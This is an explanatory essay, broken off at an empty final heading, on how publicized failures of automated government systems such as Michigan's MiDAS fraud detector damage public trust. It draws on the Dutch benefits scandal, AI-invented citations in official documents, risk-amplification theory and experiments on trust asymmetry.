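# How a single publicized AI failure damages trust in the institution that used the system

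## Trust, legitimacy and what counts as an AI failure

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes money and whom to investigate for fraud. When such a system makes a serious mistake that becomes news, readers who never dealt with it may come to trust it less, along with other systems and the agency that used it. Researchers in psychology, political science and public administration study this loss of trust, and they distinguish several concepts that people often treat as one. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud illustrates most of them.

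### The Michigan case

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for much of its fraud detection. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When a claimant's record did not match what an employer had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as intentional fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two or four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed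 within 30 days nor paid, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages. Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed.

The agency created some of the discrepancies by averaging wages. Benefits depend on what a person earned in a given week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter, so the agency divided the total evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and drew benefits for the remaining eight, averaging assigned $500 to every week, and the worker appeared to have hidden eight weeks of earnings. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

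Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 he received notice that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

State officials eventually reviewed the accusations from those two years, which concerned 49,910 people. The agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff reviewed 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator,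 or about 70 percent overall. The higher figure of 93 percent that press accounts often give comes from an earlier stage of the review, when staff had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 computer-made findings (Associated Press, 2017).

The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some findings were also reversed without proof of innocence. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72 percent of one batch of reversals to averaged wages. Staff reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The 70 percent is therefore best read as the share of reviewed fraud accusations that the state could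 not sustain.

The state was slow to make amends. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In January 2017 Wanda Stokes, the official the governor had appointed to sort out the problem, apologized in an interview with the Associated Press (2017). That month a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting on any finding until staff had reviewed it, and by then a new law required a person to verify fraud findings. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Refunds came to more than $20.8 million, though the Michigan Governor's Office was still looking for about 500 people who had not collected theirs when it published *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

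Compensation beyond refunds took longer because the state fought against paying it (Michigan Public, 2022). In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a settlement that October. A judge gave final approval to the $20 million deal in January 2024, and Bridge Michigan reported that the money would go to about 3,200 people.

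### Trust, reliance and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to depend on a person, system or institution whose conduct one cannot fully check. Michigan claimants could check very little. The agency gave no facts about the alleged fraud in its questionnaire, and did not explain in the notice that followed why it believed a false statement had been deliberate.

Careful researchers also specify whom or what people trust. A claimant might distrust MiDAS but still trust a caseworker at the agency. Another might think that software is generally sound but that this agency is not competent to buy it. A survey question about "trust in AI" would miss both attitudes.

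Reliance is what people do with a system's advice or service, whereas trust is what they say they feel about it. The two differ most clearly where the public has no alternative. In November 2026 Michigan replaced its unemployment platform with MiUI. People can no longer file a new claim by telephone (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). A worker whom the state wrongly accused in 2014, and who loses a job now, still has to apply to the same agency, must certify for benefits every week and may have to answer a questionnaire. The agency advises people to respond promptly to any questionnaires that arrive during the changeover and says it will review each late certification individually (Daily Press, 2026, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*). Counting log-ins would show steady reliance but not whether the worker trusts the agency. Customers who lose trust in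 a company can often leave, so evidence about them applies to government only with allowance for that difference.

People may also stop using a service without distrusting it. One plaintiff in the federal suit admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's e-mails and neglected the letters in her online account because she was no longer seeking benefits.

Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide and that people should therefore accept even its unwelcome decisions. Unlike trust, it concerns authority more than competence. A taxpayer may expect the tax office to make mistakes and still consider it the proper body to assess taxes. A person may also believe that a decision was correct but deny that the institution was entitled to reach it in that way. Another plaintiff in the federal suit conceded that she had misreported her wages, though she maintained that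 it was a mistake, and signed a consent judgment admitting the fraud. She still pressed her claim that the state had taken her money without proper notice.

The claimants made this kind of argument before the Michigan Supreme Court. They said the agency had seized their property without meaningful notice or an opportunity to be heard, an objection that would hold even if the program had never accused the wrong person. The court was ruling on law, whereas social scientists treat legitimacy as a belief, which they measure by asking people. But people may also look for notice and a hearing when they judge whether an authority has treated them properly.

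Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, made both kinds of complaint to Bridge Michigan after the settlement. He called algorithms "incredibly stupid" at judging human conduct, a complaint about competence that a better program could in principle resolve. He also said that "machines should not control our lives", an objection that no improvement in accuracy would resolve.

### Automated decision systems and the label "AI"

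An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. It may use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, or it may follow rules that people have written. The definition includes systems that strongly shape decisions because a person can be named on a file without having used their own judgment. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they worked from the same rules as the computer. Reviewers reversed fewer of the cases that had gone to an investigator, but this is weak evidence that the investigators helped, since those cases may have differed from the rest to begin with.

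The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and ran on "logic trees", which are branching rules of the form "if the claimant does not reply, find fraud". The court described no machine learning in it. A software company wrote the code, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions. In large part, then, the program did what the agency had specified, and the failure was in the policy, which the software carried out quickly and on a large scale.

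The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI, nonetheless includes MiDAS, and Pitt described the case as a warning about over-reliance on artificial intelligence. Other well-known cases also vary in the technology they used. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on matching and averaging income data, while the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that learned from data.

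For research on public trust, whether people call a system AI matters at least as much as how it was engineered. Someone who remembers MiDAS as "the AI that accused innocent people" may judge a later system by that memory, even if the two share only the label. The engineering still affects how an agency can explain a failure. Michigan's officials could trace a large group of wrong findings to a single averaging rule, name it and withdraw it. The errors of a model trained on millions of records may have no such single cause, and an agency may find them harder to explain to the people affected.

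### Kinds of error and sizes of effect

A false positive occurs when a system flags someone it should not, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone it should flag. MiDAS became notorious for false positives, but the same agency also made payments it should have stopped. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that a state audit found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. An agency can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it flags people on weaker evidence, it will catch more fraud but also flag more honest people.

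Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what it is meant to detect. MiDAS often correctly flagged an overpayment but wrongly classified it as intentional, so the same case could be a true positive for overpayment and a false positive for fraud.

An error rate is also unclear unless its denominator is stated. Michigan's 85 percent is a share of accusations. The false positive rate, in the statistical sense, is the share of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged, and it can be low even when most accusations are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 claimants cheat. A system catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 1,980 people. Of its 2,880 accusations, 69 percent are false. The agency could truthfully announce that the system clears 98 percent of honest claimants, while a newspaper could truthfully report that more than two in three accusations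 are wrong. The two statements would probably give readers very different views of the system.

Experiments on trust measure their results in another unit, the effect size, or d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If one group reads about a failure and rates an agency 55 out of 100 on average, another group reads a neutral story and rates it 65, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5.

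### From error to repair

An error by an automated decision system becomes a publicized failure when people it did not affect learn about it, usually through the news. The error can continue for a long time before outsiders notice. Publicity follows if someone uncovers it and others repeat the story. In Michigan, the local television station FOX 17 (2016) had reported on flaws in one such system for about a year when the state's auditor general published a critical audit in April 2016.

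People who hear that an AI system failed may lose trust in it. Their distrust may spread to other systems that seem similar, to the agency that used the system, and perhaps to government as a whole. It may also stop at any of these points. For example, a person may conclude only that one program was bad.

Blame determines who answers for the failure. In January 2017 Stokes reassigned the director of the Unemployment Insurance Agency, while claimants sued both the agency and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. Trust repair is what an institution says and does to regain trust, such as apologizing, explaining, correcting the fault or paying compensation. These steps need not come in a fixed order. For example, Michigan's agency turned off automatic fraud findings more than a year before the public learned of the 93 percent figure.

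In May 2017 Stokes said that the agency was "working hard to rebuild trust". The remark is evidence that officials believed they had lost the public's trust, but it does not show how much they had lost, or among whom. When the replacement platform opened in November 2026, more than nine years later, the agency still hoped, according to Briscoe, to "gradually rebuild public trust through consistent performance".

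## How an error becomes a public scandal

Most errors by automated decision systems go unnoticed except by the person affected and perhaps a caseworker. A Michigan claimant who opened a fraud notice saw one disputed bill. For the errors to become a scandal, someone had to compare many such notices, trace them to the same program and persuade other people to care. An error that harms thousands of people can therefore stay obscure for years, even though a few false footnotes can make international news within days.

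### The social amplification of risk

The best-known account of this mismatch comes from research on hazards such as nuclear power and toxic waste. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern. One example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, and the whole industry faced stricter regulation and stronger opposition as a result.

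Their framework begins with an event, such as an accident, a discovery or a report of harm. People learn of it through signals, which are pieces of information about the risk. A signal can carry facts, inferences, value judgments and symbols. One fact in the Michigan case is that staff reversed most of the computer-made findings they reviewed. The claim that the program could not distinguish a mistake from fraud is an inference, and the claim that the state should never have used it is a value judgment. A headline about a "robot accuser" would add a symbol.

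Signals then pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include scientists, the agency that manages the risk, news organizations, activist groups, and friends and co-workers. Each station ignores most of what it receives, interprets the rest and passes on a new version. Amplification here includes weakening a signal as well as strengthening it. Kasperson and colleagues write that the outcome can be affected by the information's volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes. Some experimental evidence supports the role of retelling. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain of people, and the risk grew as the message changed.

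The public then interprets the event using mental shortcuts and personal values. Political groups may take up the issue, and their members then tend to resist new information that conflicts with the group's view. People also judge what the event suggests about the future, and may start to shun a place or technology associated with it.

These responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, new regulation, lower acceptance of other technologies and less trust in institutions. People then react to those effects, and the consequences spread further. When Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

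Kasperson and colleagues called all this a "fledgling" framework. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, argue that researchers cannot test it empirically, because it depends on metaphors and on many factors that influence one another. They study newspaper coverage of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. American papers mostly described an isolated natural disaster, while German papers discussed Germany's own energy policy. Germany then sped up its exit from nuclear power. The coverage may have changed German opinion, but Germany's long history of protest against nuclear energy also shaped the coverage, and Bearth and Siegrist conclude that nobody can fully separate the two influences.

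They also object that the word "amplification" implies that someone knows the right level of concern. This matters for government software because the experts who might set that level often work for the agency at fault. In Michigan the public at first worried too little, and publicity brought its concern closer to what the harm warranted. Kasperson and colleagues allow for such cases by describing amplification as a possible corrective to overly narrow technical assessments. The framework is most useful here as a list of the places where a report of an error can spread or die out.

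### Signal value

The framework's concept of signal value draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, one of its co-authors. An event has high signal value if it suggests that a risk is new or worse than people had understood. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, since people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm if people conclude that the operators do not understand or control the technology. In such cases, the death toll and cost are poor predictors of the reaction, because people are responding to the accidents they now expect.

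By this reasoning, a clerk's typing error is like the train wreck, because readers know how such mistakes happen and assume they are isolated. When a program wrongly flags someone for fraud, readers may wonder how many others it has wrongly flagged and whether anyone at the agency knows how it works.

Officials' actions can also have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues give several examples, though these are illustrations rather than measurements. If regulators resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are concealing the risk. If scientists dispute a study, people may infer that the experts do not understand the hazard. If regulators say that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the managers do not care about those who will be harmed. An agency that answers a wrongful accusation by quoting its low error rate risks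 giving the same impression, even if the rate is correct.

### Invented citations in official documents

Four features seem likely to make an AI error newsworthy: a named victim, a mistake that is absurd or easy to check, a single fault that affects many people, and officials who deny the error. One test of this list is a series of episodes in 2025 and 2026 in which official documents in several countries cited research that did not exist, a mistake language models are prone to make. The documents did not decide anyone's benefits or taxes, so direct harm to individuals cannot explain the attention they received.

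In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released a report on Americans' health that cited studies nobody could find, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). That November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar problem in Canada, where the consulting firm's report for a provincial government on its shortage of nurses and doctors cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

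On April 10, 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. At least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography were invented, according to Scroll.in. Tech Labari's *South Africa's Draft AI Policy Allegedly Contains AI Hallucinations* credits the news site News24, which published its report on April 25, with exposing them. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy the next day, after an internal investigation had confirmed the problem, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa's AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026). Malatsi said that, most likely, AI had generated the citations and nobody had verified them, and he promised consequences for the staff responsible. Scroll.in called it the first time a government had withdrawn a document for this reason.

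In June 2026 HHS issued new funding rules for programs to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required grantees to teach "body literacy" and supported the idea with seven citations. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organizations that sued, checked all seven. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two articles appeared to be wholly invented, and three had real authors but named journals that had never published them. The closest real articles did not support the department's claims either. One dealt with infections among adults with multiple partners, though HHS had cited it on adolescent decision-making. On August 19 Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that such references were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and temporarily blocked the rules. The phrase expresses a suspicion, not a finding that anyone had used AI.

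Ease of checking best fits these cases. Anyone with a library catalog can find out that a cited article does not exist, and readers need no technical knowledge to understand what went wrong. A journalist in South Africa and an opposing lawyer in Washington could both do the checking. Exposing MiDAS, by contrast, required access to claimants' files and some understanding of how the agency averaged wages.

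The South African error was also absurd, because the document with the false sources was about governing AI. The Next Web treated this as central to the scandal and quoted the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee, who suggested that the department "skip using ChatGPT this time". Six bad references out of 67 would be a modest fault in most bibliographies, but Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) said the episode raised questions about the state's ability to regulate AI.

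The South African error became a scandal without a named victim. The researchers credited with work they had not written had some reason to complain, but no one received a bill because of a false footnote. A single fault also did not have to affect many people, as repeated failures may have had a similar effect. Scroll.in presented South Africa as one of five recent cases in which AI had embarrassed a government, so each new case could serve as further evidence of a pattern.

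An error can also become a scandal without a denial. Malatsi admitted the failure within about a day of the News24 report and called it "a major embarrassment", but the story still spread abroad. The admission and the withdrawal were themselves news. This does not mean that candor made matters worse, since a denial might have kept the story in the news for much longer.

The American case also shows that a news organization can choose which part of a story to emphasize. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026), written five days after the ruling, had a headline about abstinence policy. By September 2, *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) had a headline about fake sources. Both headlines were fair, since Cooper's main concern was that HHS had imposed conditions that Congress did not intend or that the department had not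 justified, and the citations were one part of that argument. But readers of the later story would have taken away a lesson about AI.

If a story broke without a particular feature, that feature is not necessary for publicity. Such cases cannot show how much any feature raises the odds of publicity, because that would require comparing them with the invented citations that nobody has noticed.

### The slow discovery of the Dutch benefits scandal

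In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office demanded ruinous repayments from parents over small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. The affair took years to become a scandal, even though it had many identifiable victims with large debts. *Beware of the watchdog* (2025), an article in *Journalism*, examines the affair using data from 2004 to 2021 and a closer analysis of three critical parts of the story. It studies politics–media–politics dynamics, in which politicians' actions influence the news, which then influences politicians. Records of the affair contain evidence of this loop in both the making of the harsh policy and its exposure.

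The press had helped create the problem it later helped expose. A parliamentary inquiry found that journalists and members of parliament had spurred each other on to demand tougher policy, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). In 2013, newspapers had reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim benefits. The inquiry concluded that the newspapers had copied one another and hyped a more complicated reality. The uproar was one reason the tax office became more aggressive. In the framework's terms, the news had amplified the risk of fraud, while the risk of false accusation received little attention.

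Warnings about the second risk came early, but a named complainant and a shocking sum were not enough to cause a public scandal. On June 22, 2014, Kristel de Waal e-mailed the childcare spokespeople of four parties about people who had to repay €150,000, according to a debate transcript from the publisher 1848. Two of the parties asked questions in parliament, but the member who recalled the e-mail said that many children would have been spared if the recipients had taken a real interest. In a 2021 debate, another member complained that colleagues had shown almost no interest in a dossier of complaints (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021).

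The national ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017. According to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication site, the responsible junior minister, Menno Snel, grasped the scale and seriousness of the first known group of cases, involving about 300 parents, only in May or June 2019. Officials then found similar cases, and later recognized that the all-or-nothing repayment rules had hurt many more families whom nobody had accused of fraud. The government resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2021). Snel's realization came nearly five years after de Waal's e-mail, and the resignation came more than six and a half years after it.

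A few persistent people appear to have driven the final stage. One member of parliament told DutchNews (2021) that it took three years of almost full-time work with another member and two journalists, using parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. This is a participant's own account, but the official document also lists questions from Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, among the early warnings.

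The journalist Jesse Frederik disputes the view that officials had hidden the truth. Members of parliament had discussed in debates and hearings how small errors were ruining parents, and had even voted on motions about it. In his view, the facts had vanished "in a sea of irrelevance". The two views could both be right if the hardship was on the record but its scale was not. In testimony to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, a retired political reporter gave one reason for the lack of attention. The reporter's routine had been to find out what the cabinet planned and whether it had a majority, and finding out how a policy affected people was a different kind of journalism.

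### What incident databases count

Researchers often turn to catalogs such as the AI Incident Database to learn how frequently AI fails. These catalogs are useful for confirming that a kind of failure has happened and for finding documents about it, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because a failure must usually become public before anyone can list it.

Suppose one agency makes 100 serious errors and publishes its audits, so 20 of the errors become public. Another makes 1,000 and publishes nothing, and 10 become public. A database would show twice as many incidents at the first agency, although the second made ten times as many errors. Similarly, a rising total over the years may reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more reporters looking for such stories. The total also does not measure harm, since a single entry may cover tens of thousands of false accusations from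 one program or two false citations in one legal brief.

Some recorded AI incidents may not involve AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the cases had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the matter among its 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. The denial does not prove that AI played no part, but people now associate false citations with AI so strongly that they may blame it without evidence. A count of these attributions therefore reflects AI's reputation as well as its failures.

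## Why trust falls faster than it rises

People tend to lose more trust from reading about a failure than they gain from reading about a success. Researchers call this trust asymmetry. The standard evidence for it is a 1993 questionnaire about a nuclear power plant. Later researchers have asked how much of the result comes from the news being bad, and how much from the choice of nuclear power, the wording of the questions, or sound reasoning by people whose trust was already high.

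### Slovic's nuclear plant

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who developed the idea of signal value, and three colleagues showed 103 people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant, 26 of them good news and 19 bad. Participants rated how much each statement would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Some statements described opposite situations, such as the plant keeping good or poor records of its operations and fuel shipments.

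Slovic originally published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of all the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. The average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised it the most. A year without problems ranked near the bottom of the good news, below an invitation to tour the plant.

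Slovic's first reason is that failures are more visible than successes. An accident, a lie or a discovered error is a distinct incident, but it is hard to say how many good events make up one day of safe operation. A benefits agency has the same difficulty, because each correct payment is a success that nobody reports.

Bad events also affect people more than good ones once they notice them, a pattern that psychologists have found in attention, learning and decisions under uncertainty. People find bad news more believable, too. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which Siegrist and Cvetkovich told participants that a food coloring was either safe or harmful. On average, participants put more trust in the message that it was harmful.

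Distrust can also last because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds. This applies less to benefit claimants, who have to keep dealing with the agency, than to people who know it only from the news.

### The influence of existing attitudes

Slovic's participants may have disliked nuclear power before they saw the questionnaire. If so, the bad news confirmed what they already believed, and people accept such news more readily than news that contradicts their beliefs. This confirmatory bias could produce the same averages as negativity bias, a general sensitivity to bad news. To separate the two, researchers need to compare people who start with different attitudes.

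*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. People's trust after hearing news depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Those who distrusted the industry reported less trust than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people did.

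Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified food. Overall, bad news about the food had a larger effect than good news. But people with clear views for or against it interpreted the news to fit their views, which suggests that confirmatory bias explains most of the pattern. The asymmetry remained among people with intermediate attitudes. This matters for government software because many readers of a story about a benefits program will have had no prior opinion of the program.

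Eiser and White describe a more direct test, in which researchers wrote 12 events, six good and six bad, and set them in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for nuclear power, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. Similarly, good news about food additives tended to count for more when the additive was a vitamin.

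Even a disaster may leave much of people's existing attitude in place. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and questioned the same people afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometers away and to any new one, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

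### Single events and general policies

Slovic's good and bad items also differed in how specific they were. Eiser and White report a reanalysis that sorted the items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and policies that cover many occasions, such as careful selection and training of staff. A second study used items written to compare events with policies. The figures below show how far each kind of news moved trust, up or down. The two studies used different scales, so only figures within the same study can be compared.

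| Kind of news | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's items | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's items | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, second study | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, second study | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In the second study, where good and bad news were equally specific, a bad event had almost twice the effect of a good one, while good and bad policies had the same effect. Bad events also had a larger effect than good ones in the pharmaceutical industry, so prior dislike cannot fully explain the difference.

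This gives public bodies a reason to publicize rules rather than individual successes. For example, Michigan's requirement that a person verify every fraud finding covers all future cases, unlike a report of one correct finding.

Good and bad news are hard to match for size because they have no common unit. Slovic's list pairs events that are worded as opposites, but people probably expect a nuclear plant to keep good records, so learning that it does tells them little. Experiments with automated advisers allow a fairer comparison, because a success is a right answer and a failure is a wrong answer to the same kind of question.

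### Misses, false alarms and openness

Errors also differ in how much they damage trust. Eiser and White report an experiment with eight events at a nuclear plant. The events varied in whether a danger was real, whether managers treated it as real, and whether they were open with the public. In one false alarm, a faulty warning system led managers to shut down the plant and warn residents. In another, managers evacuated the staff over a suspected fire but told residents nothing.

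The researchers expected correct judgments to do more for trust than incorrect ones. The averages were −0.19 and −0.39, a difference that was not statistically significant. Openness mattered more: trust rose by 0.22 on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Caution mattered too. Trust rose by 0.37 when managers treated a situation as dangerous, and fell by about 0.95 when they treated it as safe. (The paper prints the second figure as −1.96, but its other averages imply −0.95.)

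Openly acknowledging a false alarm even raised trust, and by more than openly reporting a correct warning did. Trust fell most when managers missed a real danger and were not open about it. Participants were much more forgiving when managers admitted they had been wrong to ignore corrosion that led to a toxic release.

The tolerance of false alarms may not carry over to fraud detection, because a false accusation can cost an innocent person their tax refund, while a needless shutdown mainly inconveniences the plant. Eiser and White expected less tolerance when the supposed danger is a person, as when police must decide whether to shoot a suspect. They also tested only single false alarms, and they cited the boy who cried wolf as a reason to expect that several in a row would be different.

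### A simple model of updating

Some asymmetry would appear even if people had no bias toward bad news. Suppose a person keeps two running totals, *a* for good experience of a system and *b* for bad experience, and that trust is the good share of the total:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds *s* to *a*, and each failure adds *f* to *b*. Let *a* = 90, *b* = 10 and *s* = 1, so trust starts at 0.90.

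If *f* = 1, the person gives successes and failures equal weight. One more success raises trust from 0.90 to 91/101, or 0.901. One failure lowers it to 90/101, or 0.891, so the failure moves trust nine times as far. It then takes nine successes to bring trust back to 0.90 (99/110).

If *f* = 10, one failure lowers trust to 90/110, or 0.818. Recovery then takes 90 successes, since 180/200 = 0.90.

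In general, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is

(*a* / *b*) × (*f* / *s*)

The first factor depends on how much the person already trusts the system, and the second on how much more heavily they weigh failures. When *a* and *b* are equal, the first factor is 1, and any remaining asymmetry comes from the weights.

The case of *f* = 1 shows that part of the asymmetry is sound inference. Someone who expects nine successes in ten learns more from a failure than from another success, because the failure is more surprising. If the system keeps succeeding nine times in ten, the small gains and occasional larger losses cancel out, and their trust stays at 0.90.

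A larger *f* can also be reasonable. A reader may reasonably infer that for every reported error, nine others go unreported, which makes *f* = 10 the right weight. But if a person sees every outcome and still weighs failures ten times as heavily, their trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time will eventually settle at about 0.47.

In this model, a larger loss of trust does not necessarily take more successes to reverse. Someone with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1 also starts at 0.90 but has a tenth of the experience. With *f* = 1, a failure lowers their trust to 0.82 instead of 0.89, yet nine successes still undo it. Early failures should therefore lower trust more than later ones.

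### What the model gets right about real users

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much each success or failure changed people's trust in an algorithm. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two images they had seen before. After a first answer, they received the algorithm's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

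A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. The fairest comparisons hold the person's own performance constant, and in those, failures had about three times the effect of successes. When people were right both before and after the advice, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2. When they were wrong both times, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6. The consequences also mattered. Among people whose first answer was right, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and 3.7 if they ended up right.

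Sound inference could explain much of that three-to-one ratio. Trust at the end averaged about 71 across the three groups, and at that level the model with equal weights predicts that a failure will move trust about 2.4 times as far as a success. This calculation is rough because trust varied between people and during the session. The model also predicts a much stronger asymmetry in the most reliable condition, where final trust was 82, than in the least reliable, where it was 57. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the adjustments, which counts against this explanation. However, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a study of a robot clearing a table, found larger losses after a failure when trust was higher.

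Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted the *a*/(*a* + *b*) model to trust ratings from 39 people. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials in a simulated surveillance mission, in which drones searched for threats with 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than that of two older models. The fitted weight on failures was generally larger than the weight on successes.

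Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, reported average weights from a similar task with 130 people and a less reliable threat detector that was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. They sorted the participants into three groups by their average trust and how closely the model matched their ratings. The starting trust in the table is calculated from each group's average starting values of *a* and *b*.

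| Group | People | *s* | *f* | Starting trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.18 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 0.53 |

On average, participants gave a failure about 1.6 times as much weight as a success. But most of them, the "Bayesian decision makers", gave slightly more weight to successes. The average was higher because the disbelievers, about a fifth of the sample, gave a failure about 15 times as much weight as a success. A third group, the oscillators, had trust that fluctuated too much for the model to describe well. An average reaction to an AI failure may likewise combine mild responses from most people with severe ones from a minority.

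The disbelievers also help reconcile these experiments with the surveys. If everyone gave good and bad news equal weight, people with little trust would respond more to good news, because it would surprise them. Yet distrustful people in the nuclear survey found bad news more informative. The disbelievers started with low trust and still gave little weight to successes, so by their average figures it took about three successes to undo one failure. Low trust therefore seems to change how people weigh new evidence, which the simple model leaves out. The comparison is partly circular, though, because Chung and Yang used low trust ratings to identify the disbelievers.

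### Trust over repeated use

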